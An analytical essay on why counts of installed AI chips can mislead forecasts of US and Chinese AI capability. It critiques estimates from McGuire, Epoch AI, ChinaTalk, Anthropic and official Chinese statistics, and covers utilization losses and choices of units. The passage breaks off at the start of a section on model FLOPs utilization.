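# Why installed chip counts may mislead forecasts of national AI capability

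## Chip counts and the forecasts built on them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU or Huawei's Ascend. Analysts forecasting which countries will lead in AI often start by estimating how many of these chips each country has or can make, and their estimates figure in the American debate over which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Chip counts are a sensible starting point because nobody can train or run a large model without the hardware. But they measure only the hardware's theoretical capacity. The computing a country actually gets also depends on how many of its chips function, how many are in use, how much of their work is lost to breakdowns, and how close the software comes to the chips' specified speed.

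### What the chips do

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer multiplies and adds to turn one piece of text into another. To train the model, the computer runs it on some text, compares the output with the right answer, works backward to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For many large models, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for companies that must estimate the compute used for their models give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²², operations.

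Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, has two stages. During prefill, the chips process the whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, they produce the answer one token at a time and must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, often limits the speed of decode. Huawei sells its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, in two versions, one suited to each stage. According to Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI, the prefill version reads 1.6 terabytes a second and the other reads 4. Both contain the same computing silicon, so they count equally in a tally of arithmetic speed.

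Researchers have found that model performance improves fairly predictably as developers put more compute and data into training, a pattern called scaling laws. Buying more chips is only one way to increase training compute. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch estimate that larger numbers of chips account for about 40 percent of the growth in training compute, faster chips for 27 percent and longer training runs for the remaining third.

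More compute also lets a country serve more users, even if its models are no better. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A country with a tenth of the chips can therefore gather enough for one excellent model, but run short when it tries to support several leading companies, run many experiments or deploy the model across its economy. "National AI capability" can mean the quality of a country's best model or the amount of work its AI systems do, and the number of installed chips is more directly related to the amount of work.

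### Units

Engineers state a chip's speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. The figure depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rough rule that halving the bits doubles the speed. An H100, for example, is rated at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A national total in FLOP/s therefore means little without the number format.

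To add up different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, uses the usual method of dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e and Huawei's Ascend 950 as about 0.5. The older Ascend 910C does not natively support FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format, so Epoch's report on Huawei compares 16-bit speeds instead. Epoch calls the unit an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications.

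### From chips to a national lead

Chris McGuire made one of the more explicit forecasts in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire multiplies each chip's advertised performance, taken from Nvidia's and Huawei's public roadmaps, by an assumed production volume. In the median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. An aggressive case doubles these figures. Nvidia's production rises from 4.5 million chips to 6.75 million and then to just over 10 million over the same three years. Each new Nvidia model makes up 20 percent of the company's production in its first year and 80 percent in its second.

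Even in the aggressive case, Huawei's yearly output falls from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The share shrinks even though the number of Huawei chips grows, because Nvidia's chips get faster and Huawei's 2026 model has a lower rated performance than the earlier 910C. McGuire also notes that the compute used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. McGuire concludes that China's shortage will worsen, that US export controls are working and that Washington should keep them.

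McGuire has a stake in that conclusion. He coordinated US policy on technology competition with China at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, according to his Council on Foreign Relations profile. Washington imposed and tightened the chip controls during those years. He now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, where his research includes how such controls protect American advantages.

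The projection doesn't account for whether chips are in use or how well they perform in practice. It counts each one at its advertised speed from the year it was made. McGuire acknowledges this in an appendix and expects real-world tests to widen the American lead. He cites a finding from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that Huawei's 910C performs only 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H200, though its rated performance is 80 percent of the H200's. If that ratio held for all of Huawei's chips, the 4 percent for 2026 would fall to 3 percent, which hardly changes the conclusion. But this adjustment corrects only for weak Chinese software and reliability, not for any American chips that sit in warehouses or wait for power.

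Epoch repeated the calculation in September 2026 with newer figures. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarize the result as Huawei making a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with a seventh of the performance, for roughly 25 times less compute. The full report from Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026. About 1.07 million are Ascend 950s, each equivalent to half an H100, and 430,000 are 910Cs, each equivalent to about four-fifths of one, for a total of about 880,000 H100e. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100e. Huawei's total is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, close to McGuire's aggressive case. This agreement provides less support than it seems to, because both calculations multiply estimated production by the manufacturers' own specifications, and neither covers what happens after delivery.

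Epoch makes no policy request in its comparison, though it credits export controls with much of Huawei's disadvantage. It says it measures compute mainly to understand AI progress and its effects on society. It is also more open about the limits of its figures. The H100e figures leave out memory, networking and software, and Epoch thinks they probably overstate Huawei's actual performance, because Huawei's programming software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Using a different unit, however, can narrow the gap. In a scenario where Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its 2028 output is about 1 percent of Nvidia's by arithmetic speed but 3.2 percent by memory bandwidth.

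Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the maker of the Claude models, takes this reasoning furthest, from chips to a lead measured in months. It starts from an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, the same figures as McGuire's aggressive case. It also cites a study which estimates that America would have roughly 11 times the compute of China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Anthropic then links compute to capability through scaling laws and through the larger number of experiments that a company with more chips can run in search of better algorithms. AI systems increasingly do some of that research themselves, which would compound the advantage. In the paper's favourable scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028.

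Anthropic shows no calculation of how 11 times the compute would produce a lead of that length, and it makes no allowance for idle or broken chips on either side. In its unfavourable scenario, Chinese models trail by only a few months despite weak domestic chip production, because Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them in other countries and train on the outputs of American models. So domestic chip supply is a poor guide to capability in half of Anthropic's own argument. The company also competes with the Chinese developers it describes. It asks for tighter chip controls, action against training on American models' outputs, and government support for American AI exports, all of which would help its business.

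Comparing Huawei's yearly output with Nvidia's understates China's compute relative to the United States, because Chinese firms also own and rent many Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* attributes 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven, compared with 25 for Nvidia's output to Huawei's.

### Owning chips and getting work from them

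A country's chip count is a stock, measured on a given date, whereas the work those chips do is a flow, measured over a period. Electricity statistics separate the two. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* explains that a power station's nameplate capacity, in megawatts, is the most it can produce. Its generation is measured in megawatt-hours. In a day, a 100-megawatt plant generates 2,400 megawatt-hours at full output, but only 720 if it averages 30 percent of its capacity. Engineers call that percentage the capacity factor, and IEEE's *Capacity factor* describes it as answering a question that installed capacity alone cannot.

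AI has no such routine statistic for countries. Epoch's sales database aims to count chips at delivery, when they may still need installing, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, while most frontier developers use chips that belong to someone else. The path from the stock to the work looks like this:

delivered compute = chips × rated speed × share in service × occupancy × productive time share × MFU × hours

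| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Chips | The number of AI chips the country has, whether or not they are working. |
| Rated speed | The maximum operations per second on the specification sheet, for a stated number format. |
| Share in service | The fraction of those chips that operators have installed, powered up and kept working. |
| Occupancy | The fraction of in-service chip-hours in which the chips have a job. |
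| Productive time share | The fraction of a job's running time that remains after failures, restarts and repeated work. |
| Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) | The operations per second that the model's mathematics requires, divided by the rated speed of the chips running it. |
| Hours | The length of the period, which becomes seconds when the speed is per second. |

Losses that look tolerable one at a time compound. In an illustrative case with round numbers, 100,000 H100s run for a year with 90 percent in service, 70 percent occupancy, a productive time share of 90 percent and an MFU of 40 percent. At their 16-bit rated speed the chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations, but they deliver about 7 × 10²⁶, less than a quarter of that.

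The European Commission lets companies choose how to estimate the compute of a training run. One of the two methods it describes is a shorter version of this formula, which multiplies the number of chips by the duration, peak speed and average utilisation. For a run of 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, that gives about 10²³ operations. One efficiency term is enough for a single run because the calculation covers only the chips used in it, whereas a national estimate must also account for installed chips that sit idle.

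Published figures can combine several factors, so analysts may count some of them twice. If a developer calculates average utilisation from all the chip-hours of a run, including those lost to crashes, the result already accounts for the lost time. An analyst who then subtracts time for crashes counts it twice. DeepSeek's figure of 60 percent of H100 performance for the 910C can lead to the same mistake. The chip already counts as 0.8 H100e because its rated speed is lower. Multiplying that by 0.6 gives 0.48 H100e, but the measured performance was 0.6, so the correct multiplier is 0.75.

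Google's engineers avoid the overlap by applying each measure only to the time that the previous one counted. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) first measures the time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once, as a share of the fleet's capacity. The second measure is the share of that time that produced saved progress, which excludes work lost in a crash. The third compares the ideal running time with the actual one for the productive time. The first measure is stricter than occupancy. A training job that needs 1,000 chips and holds 990 makes no progress, but an ordinary occupancy figure would count 990 chips as busy.

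The formula fits inference less well. A chip in the decode stage may run as fast as its memory allows and still have a low MFU, and better memory can let it serve more users without changing its rated speed. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while rated 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

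The later factors change a forecast only when they vary enough between countries or over time. If two countries lost the same share of their rated capacity, the ratio of their rated stocks would still be a sound comparison. If the losses differ, their importance depends on the size of the gap. A twofold difference in efficiency matters little to a 25-fold gap between two manufacturers, but it could matter a great deal to a 12-month lead. New AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months worldwide. If a country's compute grows at that pace but it gets half as much from each chip as its rival, it is in effect nine months further behind than its chip count implies.

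## How a country's AI chips are counted

The number of chips, the first factor in that formula, is an estimate. Governments don't publish registers of the AI chips on their territory, and cloud companies seldom disclose who rents theirs. Analysts estimate the number from chipmakers' sales, lists of known clusters, satellite images of data centres and, for China, official totals. Careful counts of the same country's chips can differ several-fold, often because they include different things.

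### Sales and shipment records

For a sales-based count, analysts use financial reports, prices and shipment figures to estimate how many units of each model a chipmaker has sold, then convert the totals to H100 equivalents (H100e). This works well for legal sales by listed companies but poorly for smuggled chips. Even a good sales record rarely shows where a chip ended up or who uses it.

Aqib Zakaria made a count of this kind in April 2026, in the first part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Zakaria's total for China is about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

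| Part | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

Legal imports are the most certain part of the count, because the sellers are public companies and several of the chips were made specially for China. The largest group is the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules. China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, but they count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), which understates their value for inference. Among domestic makers, Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e. The number of domestic chips is less uncertain than how many H100s each one is worth.

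Smuggled chips leave no sales records in China, so their number must be estimated. For 2024, Zakaria uses a figure of 140,000 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The 2025 figure of 312,000 is the median result of a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times to show how the totals vary. The result depends heavily on the ranges. When news broke that executives at the server maker Supermicro had allegedly planned to sell China Nvidia chips worth $2.6 billion, Zakaria raised the lower bound, and the median rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

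Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimates the quantity in two ways, using evidence from the export side and from the Chinese side. The export-side estimate starts with known allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of that. Epoch discounts the total for allegations that may be false, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The Chinese-side estimate multiplies the number of grey-market sellers by the chips each one sells in a year, which gives about 700,000.

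The export-side figure depends on the assumption that journalists and investigators detect about a quarter of the diverted chips. Epoch chose that rate partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent. The number of sellers on the Chinese side is also uncertain, and each could sell from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch and Zakaria both build on the CNAS work, so the overlap between their ranges is weaker evidence than if the two studies were unrelated.

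Zakaria's and Epoch's estimates of smuggled chips differ partly because of units. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled, about a third of them older A100s. Zakaria counts these as 140,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), while Epoch converts the same estimate to 103,000. Epoch also thinks that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Replacing Zakaria's figure with Epoch's median would raise the total for China from 2.8 million to about 3.05 million H100e, a small change compared with the uncertainty in that total.

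That uncertainty may be narrower than Zakaria's range implies. The four low ends in the table add up to 1.75 million and the four high ends to 4.8 million, which almost exactly matches the range for the total. Adding the ends this way assumes that the four estimates are either all too high or all too low. If their errors are unrelated, some will cancel, and the true 90 percent range is narrower. However, a tally of sales doesn't subtract chips that leave the stock, and Zakaria notes that the total includes chips that have burned out since their purchase.

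### Location, ownership and access

The largest part of ChinaTalk's total is chips outside China that are used through remote access, which means renting chips over a network when they are in another country or belong to another firm. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, through a Japanese cloud provider. These chips belong in Japan's total if one counts by ownership, but in China's if one counts by access.

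According to Zakaria's figures, China has about 1.8 million H100e if chips are counted by location (the sum of the table's first three rows) and 2.8 million if they are counted by access. A count by ownership would fall between the two, because the remote category includes both clusters that Chinese companies built abroad and capacity that they rent.

Counting chips by who has access to them also affects the US total. Epoch's 72 percent share for the United States comes to about 14.4 million of the roughly 20 million H100e that ChinaTalk uses as the global total, or eight times the amount inside China. If American firms owned all the chips that Chinese companies use remotely, a count by access would move about a million H100e from the US total to China's, and the ratio would fall to less than five. An analyst who adds the rented chips to China's total without subtracting them from another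 country's counts them twice.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese firms rent. Zakaria's figure of one million comes from another simulation, which covers known projects in Southeast Asia and elsewhere and applies a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer. The missing data also supports ChinaTalk's proposal that the US government require cloud companies to identify their customers.

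King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets the limits much further apart, at 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure adds up reported rentals. The upper figure is global sales minus China's own purchases, chips held by companies that don't rent them out, and compute reserved for American frontier developers. It includes every chip that a Chinese customer could conceivably rent, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower limit. With 670,000 in place of Zakaria's million, China's total by access would be about 2.5 million.

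Analysts also disagree about what rented chips can be used for. Zakaria writes that delays over long distances probably rule out large-scale training on them, but the Carnegie Endowment finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Carnegie's account is more convincing, because the chips that must exchange data very quickly during training sit in the same building. Their distance from the engineers in Beijing matters much less.

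Access is therefore the best basis for forecasting what Chinese developers can do next year. A forecast that assumes a conflict or tighter export rules should instead start from the chips inside China. The rentals are legal under current US law, and many customers in Southeast Asia have signed for five to seven years, but Carnegie points out that the US Commerce Department already has the authority to restrict them.

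### Lists of known clusters

Analysts also count chips by searching company announcements, news reports and public documents for large AI systems and recording the size, owner and location of each. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), from Epoch and its collaborators, used public data from 2019 to 2025 to list more than 500 such systems worldwide. A list like this provides details that national sales figures cannot, such as how quickly the largest systems grow. By 2025 the leading ones had more than 100,000 chips.

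The list covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Estimating a world total from it requires multiplying by five to ten, so the coverage estimate alone introduces a twofold uncertainty.

The list's low coverage distorts comparisons between countries because it probably misses a larger share of capacity in some than in others. American companies often advertise their largest clusters to investors and customers, whereas a Chinese operator that has smuggled chips or fears sanctions has good reason to keep its clusters secret. If a list caught 20 percent of American capacity and 10 percent of Chinese capacity, the ratio of American to Chinese capacity would look twice as large as it is. The list is more useful for tracking the largest known systems than for estimating each country's share of the world's compute.

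### Satellite images

Satellite images let analysts examine a site without relying on its owner. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the servers inside could draw. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye used this method to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

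The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye exclude those in the northern zone because they have few cooling towers and so are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. That leaves four apparently complete buildings. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimate that the buildings can supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. Three of the four show signs of running in satellite images. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and others show coloured ghosts around the fans, which indicates that the blades were moving when the satellite passed.

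Because cooling towers don't reveal which chips are inside, Cottier and Bye assume that each building received the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. They estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as many H100e. The Colossus 2 figure is more certain because the site is among the few with disclosed chip types and counts, as Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* notes.

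The pictures provide independent evidence of how much power the site can use and when each building started. The chip numbers are less independent because they rely on Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales. If those estimates have the wrong mix of chip models, the Horinger figure does too, and the study can't serve as a separate check on them. Moving fans show that a building is switched on, but not how much work its chips are doing.

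A comparison of two sites does not measure the gap between two countries. Epoch estimates that Horinger had received about 11 percent of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026. Many of the rest may be in smaller data centres that would be hard to identify from above.

### Announced, designed, built and operating capacity

News reports often give a single size for a data centre, but the figure may refer to an announcement, a design, a finished building or working machines. The Horinger campus has figures of all four kinds. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a page that tracks the site, mentions an unconfirmed report that the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings. One building under construction is designed for 100,000 chips, and Epoch expects it to open in early 2028. The four complete buildings could supply 286 megawatts. Epoch puts them at 216 megawatts once all four are running,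 allowing for empty racks based on a reported occupancy of about 76 percent in the surrounding district. The operating figure in November 2026 was 170 megawatts because one of the four was not yet in service.

Even after construction, more than a third of these buildings' capacity was not yet in operation. The 81,000 H100e figure already accounts for the empty racks, so discounting it for them again would give too low a number.

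The public has far less information about most sites. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026) summarizes the report, which relied on a single unnamed source. The source did not disclose the location, the cost or the chip supplier, though Z.ai has trained earlier models on Huawei's Ascend chips.

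A rough calculation suggests that only a small part of Z.ai's one-gigawatt site is operating. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for about 113,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, filling a one-gigawatt site would take about 660,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips to all its customers in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, which concludes that China can build a one-gigawatt shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. A full site would have nearly six times Horinger's compute, but Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They may have missed Z.ai's site, but counting it as a gigawatt of working compute would almost certainly be wrong.

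### Official totals

China is unusual in publishing a national total for "intelligent computing", its term for computing on AI chips. The unit is the EFLOPS, a billion billion operations per second. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the latest total as 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year. These totals are hard to interpret because officials often leave out the number format, though they could in principle be the best available, since a government has access to records that outside analysts lack.

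The way a country's AI chips are counted can greatly change the total. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's intelligent computing at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025) and at 748 EFLOPS for the first quarter of 2025 (Digital China Summit, 2025). China can't have bought seven times its existing stock of AI chips in three months.

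The most likely explanation for the jump is a change of number format. The 748 EFLOPS were 35 percent of the country's computing power, which implies a total of about 2,140 EFLOPS, compared with 280 at the end of 2024. Reported ordinary computing power had therefore also grown about sevenfold, which a rush to buy AI chips would not explain. A Beijing municipal government document defines the computing power of data centres in 32-bit operations, and the earlier national total may have used that format too. An H100 is about 15 times as fast on 16-bit numbers as on ordinary 32-bit ones, so a switch could easily produce a jump of this size. The ministry may also have changed which data centres it counts.

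International Data Corporation (IDC), in a report with the server maker Inspur that 谷 summarizes, put China's intelligent computing capacity in 2024 at 725 EFLOPS, eight times the ministry's figure of 90. A forecaster who compared the ministry's figure for 2024 with IDC's forecast of 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025 would conclude that China's AI compute had grown more than elevenfold in a year. Using IDC's figures for both years gives growth of 43 percent.

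Since mid-2025 the official series has been more consistent. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 and labels it as 16-bit. A Xinhua report in the National Bureau of Statistics' *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) gives 2,185 EFLOPS for a year later, also 16-bit, and its growth rate of 177 percent matches the two figures. The format could change again, however. Chinese developers are moving to 8-bit numbers, as the Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) describes, and a total in 8-bit operations would be about twice as large for the same chips.

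*报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) gives the National Data Administration's figure for the end of 2025 as 1,590 EFLOPS at 16 bits. Dividing that by the H100's 16-bit speed gives 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria's figures imply for chips inside China. Because the two figures come from different sources, their closeness is some of the best evidence that the sales-based count is about right, at least for chips on Chinese soil. If the official total leaves out smuggled chips, though, it should be compared with Zakaria's 1.36 million for legal imports and domestic chips, which is lower than the official figure.

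It also isn't clear how much of the official capacity was working. The same report describes the country's 13.7 million data-centre racks as in use and its 42 clusters of 10,000 or more chips as built, but uses neither term for the EFLOPS total. That total then rose by about a million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. Epoch expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in that whole year, so either other suppliers contributed a lot or the total includes chips that were not yet running.

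### Working back from demand

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, takes the opposite approach. It estimates how much computing China's AI services need, without using chip sales, then works back to the number of chips. The result is also about 2.8 million H100e. Corvino and Zakaria compared their results only after finishing, and ChinaTalk suggests that the agreement means both estimates may be roughly right.

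Corvino estimates that all of China's inference, from chatbots and business software to surveillance and video recommendations, would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve users sit idle some of the time, because traffic falls at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. If these chips work 55 percent of the time, China needs about 431,000 H100e for inference.

For training, Corvino starts from the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, adds 50 percent, suspecting that Chinese companies underreport, and arrives at a national budget of 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino assumes that training clusters run for about four months a year at 80 percent utilization, so each chip provides 2,336 hours a year and training requires another 128,000 H100e. Adding these to the earlier figure gives 558,000 after rounding, which Corvino calls the minimum number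 of chips that could do the work.

The last step is to divide 558,000 by 20 percent, the assumed share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment, which gives 2.8 million. Corvino based the 20 percent on conversations and on the range other people had proposed, and considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. The estimate would be 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

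This step discounts much of the idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes idle chips, because Corvino allowed for quiet hours in inference and for the eight months a year when training clusters sit idle. The 20 percent also covers idle time, and Corvino's explanation of it specifically mentions training hardware between runs.

ChinaTalk doesn't publish a corrected version, but its inputs are enough to make one. If 20 percent of the whole fleet is working at any moment, the number to divide is the average running load. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the sum is:

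237,000 + (298 million ÷ 8,760) ≈ 271,000 H100e

271,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

| Assumed share of the fleet at work | ChinaTalk's result (H100e) | Result from the running load (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

The original calculation could be defended if the 20 percent meant something else, such as the share of purchased chips that are installed and available for work. Four-fifths of China's chips would then be in transit, in storage or otherwise out of service, and the rest would still be idle some of the time. Corvino presents no evidence for a figure that extreme.

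The match between the two estimates is therefore weak confirmation. Without the double discount, the demand-side figure is half the supply-side one, and its range of 0.9 to 2.7 million overlaps only the lower part of Zakaria's. The two estimates also agreed at 2.8 million only because 20 percent was chosen from a range that allows almost any answer between 2 and 6 million. The demand estimate still makes it unlikely that Zakaria is wrong by a factor of ten. But if 2.8 million is correct and Corvino's workload estimates are about right, fewer than 10 percent of the chips available to China are busy at any moment, which is below the bottom of Corvino's range.

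## How much of a chip's rated speed becomes useful work

Even a chip in use seldom does half the work its rated speed implies. The rating is based on multiplying large blocks of numbers without a break. In practice, the chip often waits for data from its own memory or from other chips, and the length of the wait depends on the job as much as on the hardware. Two chips with the same rating can therefore do very different amounts of work, and which one does more may depend on whether they are training a model or answering requests.

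### What slows a chip down

Analysts usually calculate H100-equivalents (H100e) from 8-bit speeds, but newer chips can also work with 4-bit numbers. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that this roughly doubles the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and that 8-bit comparisons leave the gain out. Nvidia also publishes some ratings for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips half of the numbers because they are zero. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a paper on 4-bit training, notes that Nvidia lists 360 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second for 72 linked GB200s, twice their speed for ordinary, dense arithmetic. ChinaTalk seems to have confused sparse and dense speeds, because it gives the B200 a dense 8-bit speed of about 10 quadrillion operations per second, roughly twice the figure implied by the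 chip table in Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Epoch, 2025).

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model writes text. A model with 20 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 20 gigabytes. To produce each token for a single user, the chip reads all 20 gigabytes and does about two operations per parameter. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 170 tokens a second, which uses a third of one percent of its rated 8-bit speed. Operators get more from the chip by serving many users together, because one read of the parameters then yields a token for each user. In this example, arithmetic becomes the limit only at about 300 users. Real systems also have to read each user's conversation from memory, which slows them further.

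Training and prefill process thousands of tokens at once, so the chip does far more arithmetic each time it reads a parameter. Huawei's engineers simulated about 10,000 model designs for *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) and found that computation mostly limited training, while memory access limited inference.

A chip also needs enough memory. During training, the software must keep intermediate results until it has worked backward through the model. If they don't fit, it discards some and calculates them again later, which uses computing capacity without improving the model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American developer Reflection avoided this in the main training stage of its Beam model, using Nvidia GB300s with 288 gigabytes each. A team from Huawei and Zhejiang University trained a model of about the same size on Ascend 910Cs and recalculated results in 47 of its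 51 layers (Sun, Liu and colleagues, *HyperParallel-FSDP*, 2026). The 910C has only 128 gigabytes, but the team also had just 384 chips to spread the model across, compared with Reflection's 6,144.

Links between chips matter most in large training runs. Engineers divide the model and the text among thousands of chips, which must exchange results at every step before continuing. In the 384-chip run, the chips spent 65 percent of each step computing and 31 percent waiting for data from other chips. Dividing a model into consecutive stages also leaves some chips idle at the start and end of each step. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from China Telecom, calculates that with four stages and eight batches, chips would be idle about 27 percent of the time under a simple schedule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a job on a 512-chip cluster can run two to three times slower if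 the scheduler picks machines at random instead of neighbouring ones. Inference puts less strain on long-distance links, because a small group of chips can hold a copy of the model and serve users without waiting for the other copies.

Good software avoids much of the waiting by moving the next data while the chip computes, but small faults can slow training. Reflection found that one minor routine took up so much of each chip that data transfers stalled, and replacing it shortened every training step by 10 percent. Nvidia has had twelve more years to fix such faults in its programming software, CUDA, than Huawei has had with CANN, which appeared in 2019. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often find CANN unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei sends engineers to help customers such as Baidu and Tencent use it. Huawei also trails in software for inference. *On the Limitations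 of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, reports that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, supports them through a separate plugin that offers only some of the features available on Nvidia chips.

### The H20 in two units

For the H20, the choice of unit changes the count eightfold. The chip's arithmetic is slow, but its memory reads 4.0 terabytes a second against the H100's 3.35. China's 1.5 million or so H20s count as 224,000 H100e by rated speed, but they match about 1.8 million H100s by memory bandwidth:

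1.5 million × 4.0 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.8 million

The difference of almost 1.6 million is larger than any of the four parts of ChinaTalk's total for China, including all the chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

For inference, the higher figure, based on bandwidth, is the better guide when operators serve few users per chip, or when conversations are so long that reading them from memory takes most of the time. With one user, the 20-billion-parameter model could produce about 200 tokens a second on an H20, compared with 170 on an H100. But the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic at about 37 users, while the H100 can continue to about 300, by which point it produces nearly seven times as many tokens as the H20. For prefill and training, the figure of 224,000 is more accurate.

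The gap between training and inference is smaller for a whole year's supply of chips. A 2026 estimate puts the chips China acquires in a year at the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s if used for training, or 670,000 if used for inference. That difference is still about twofold, as large as many of the disagreements over how many chips China has.

### Model FLOPs utilization

Engineers measure how much of the rated speed a training job uses with model FLOPs utilization (MFU). The calculation goes back to Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model, as *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) notes. For training it is roughly:

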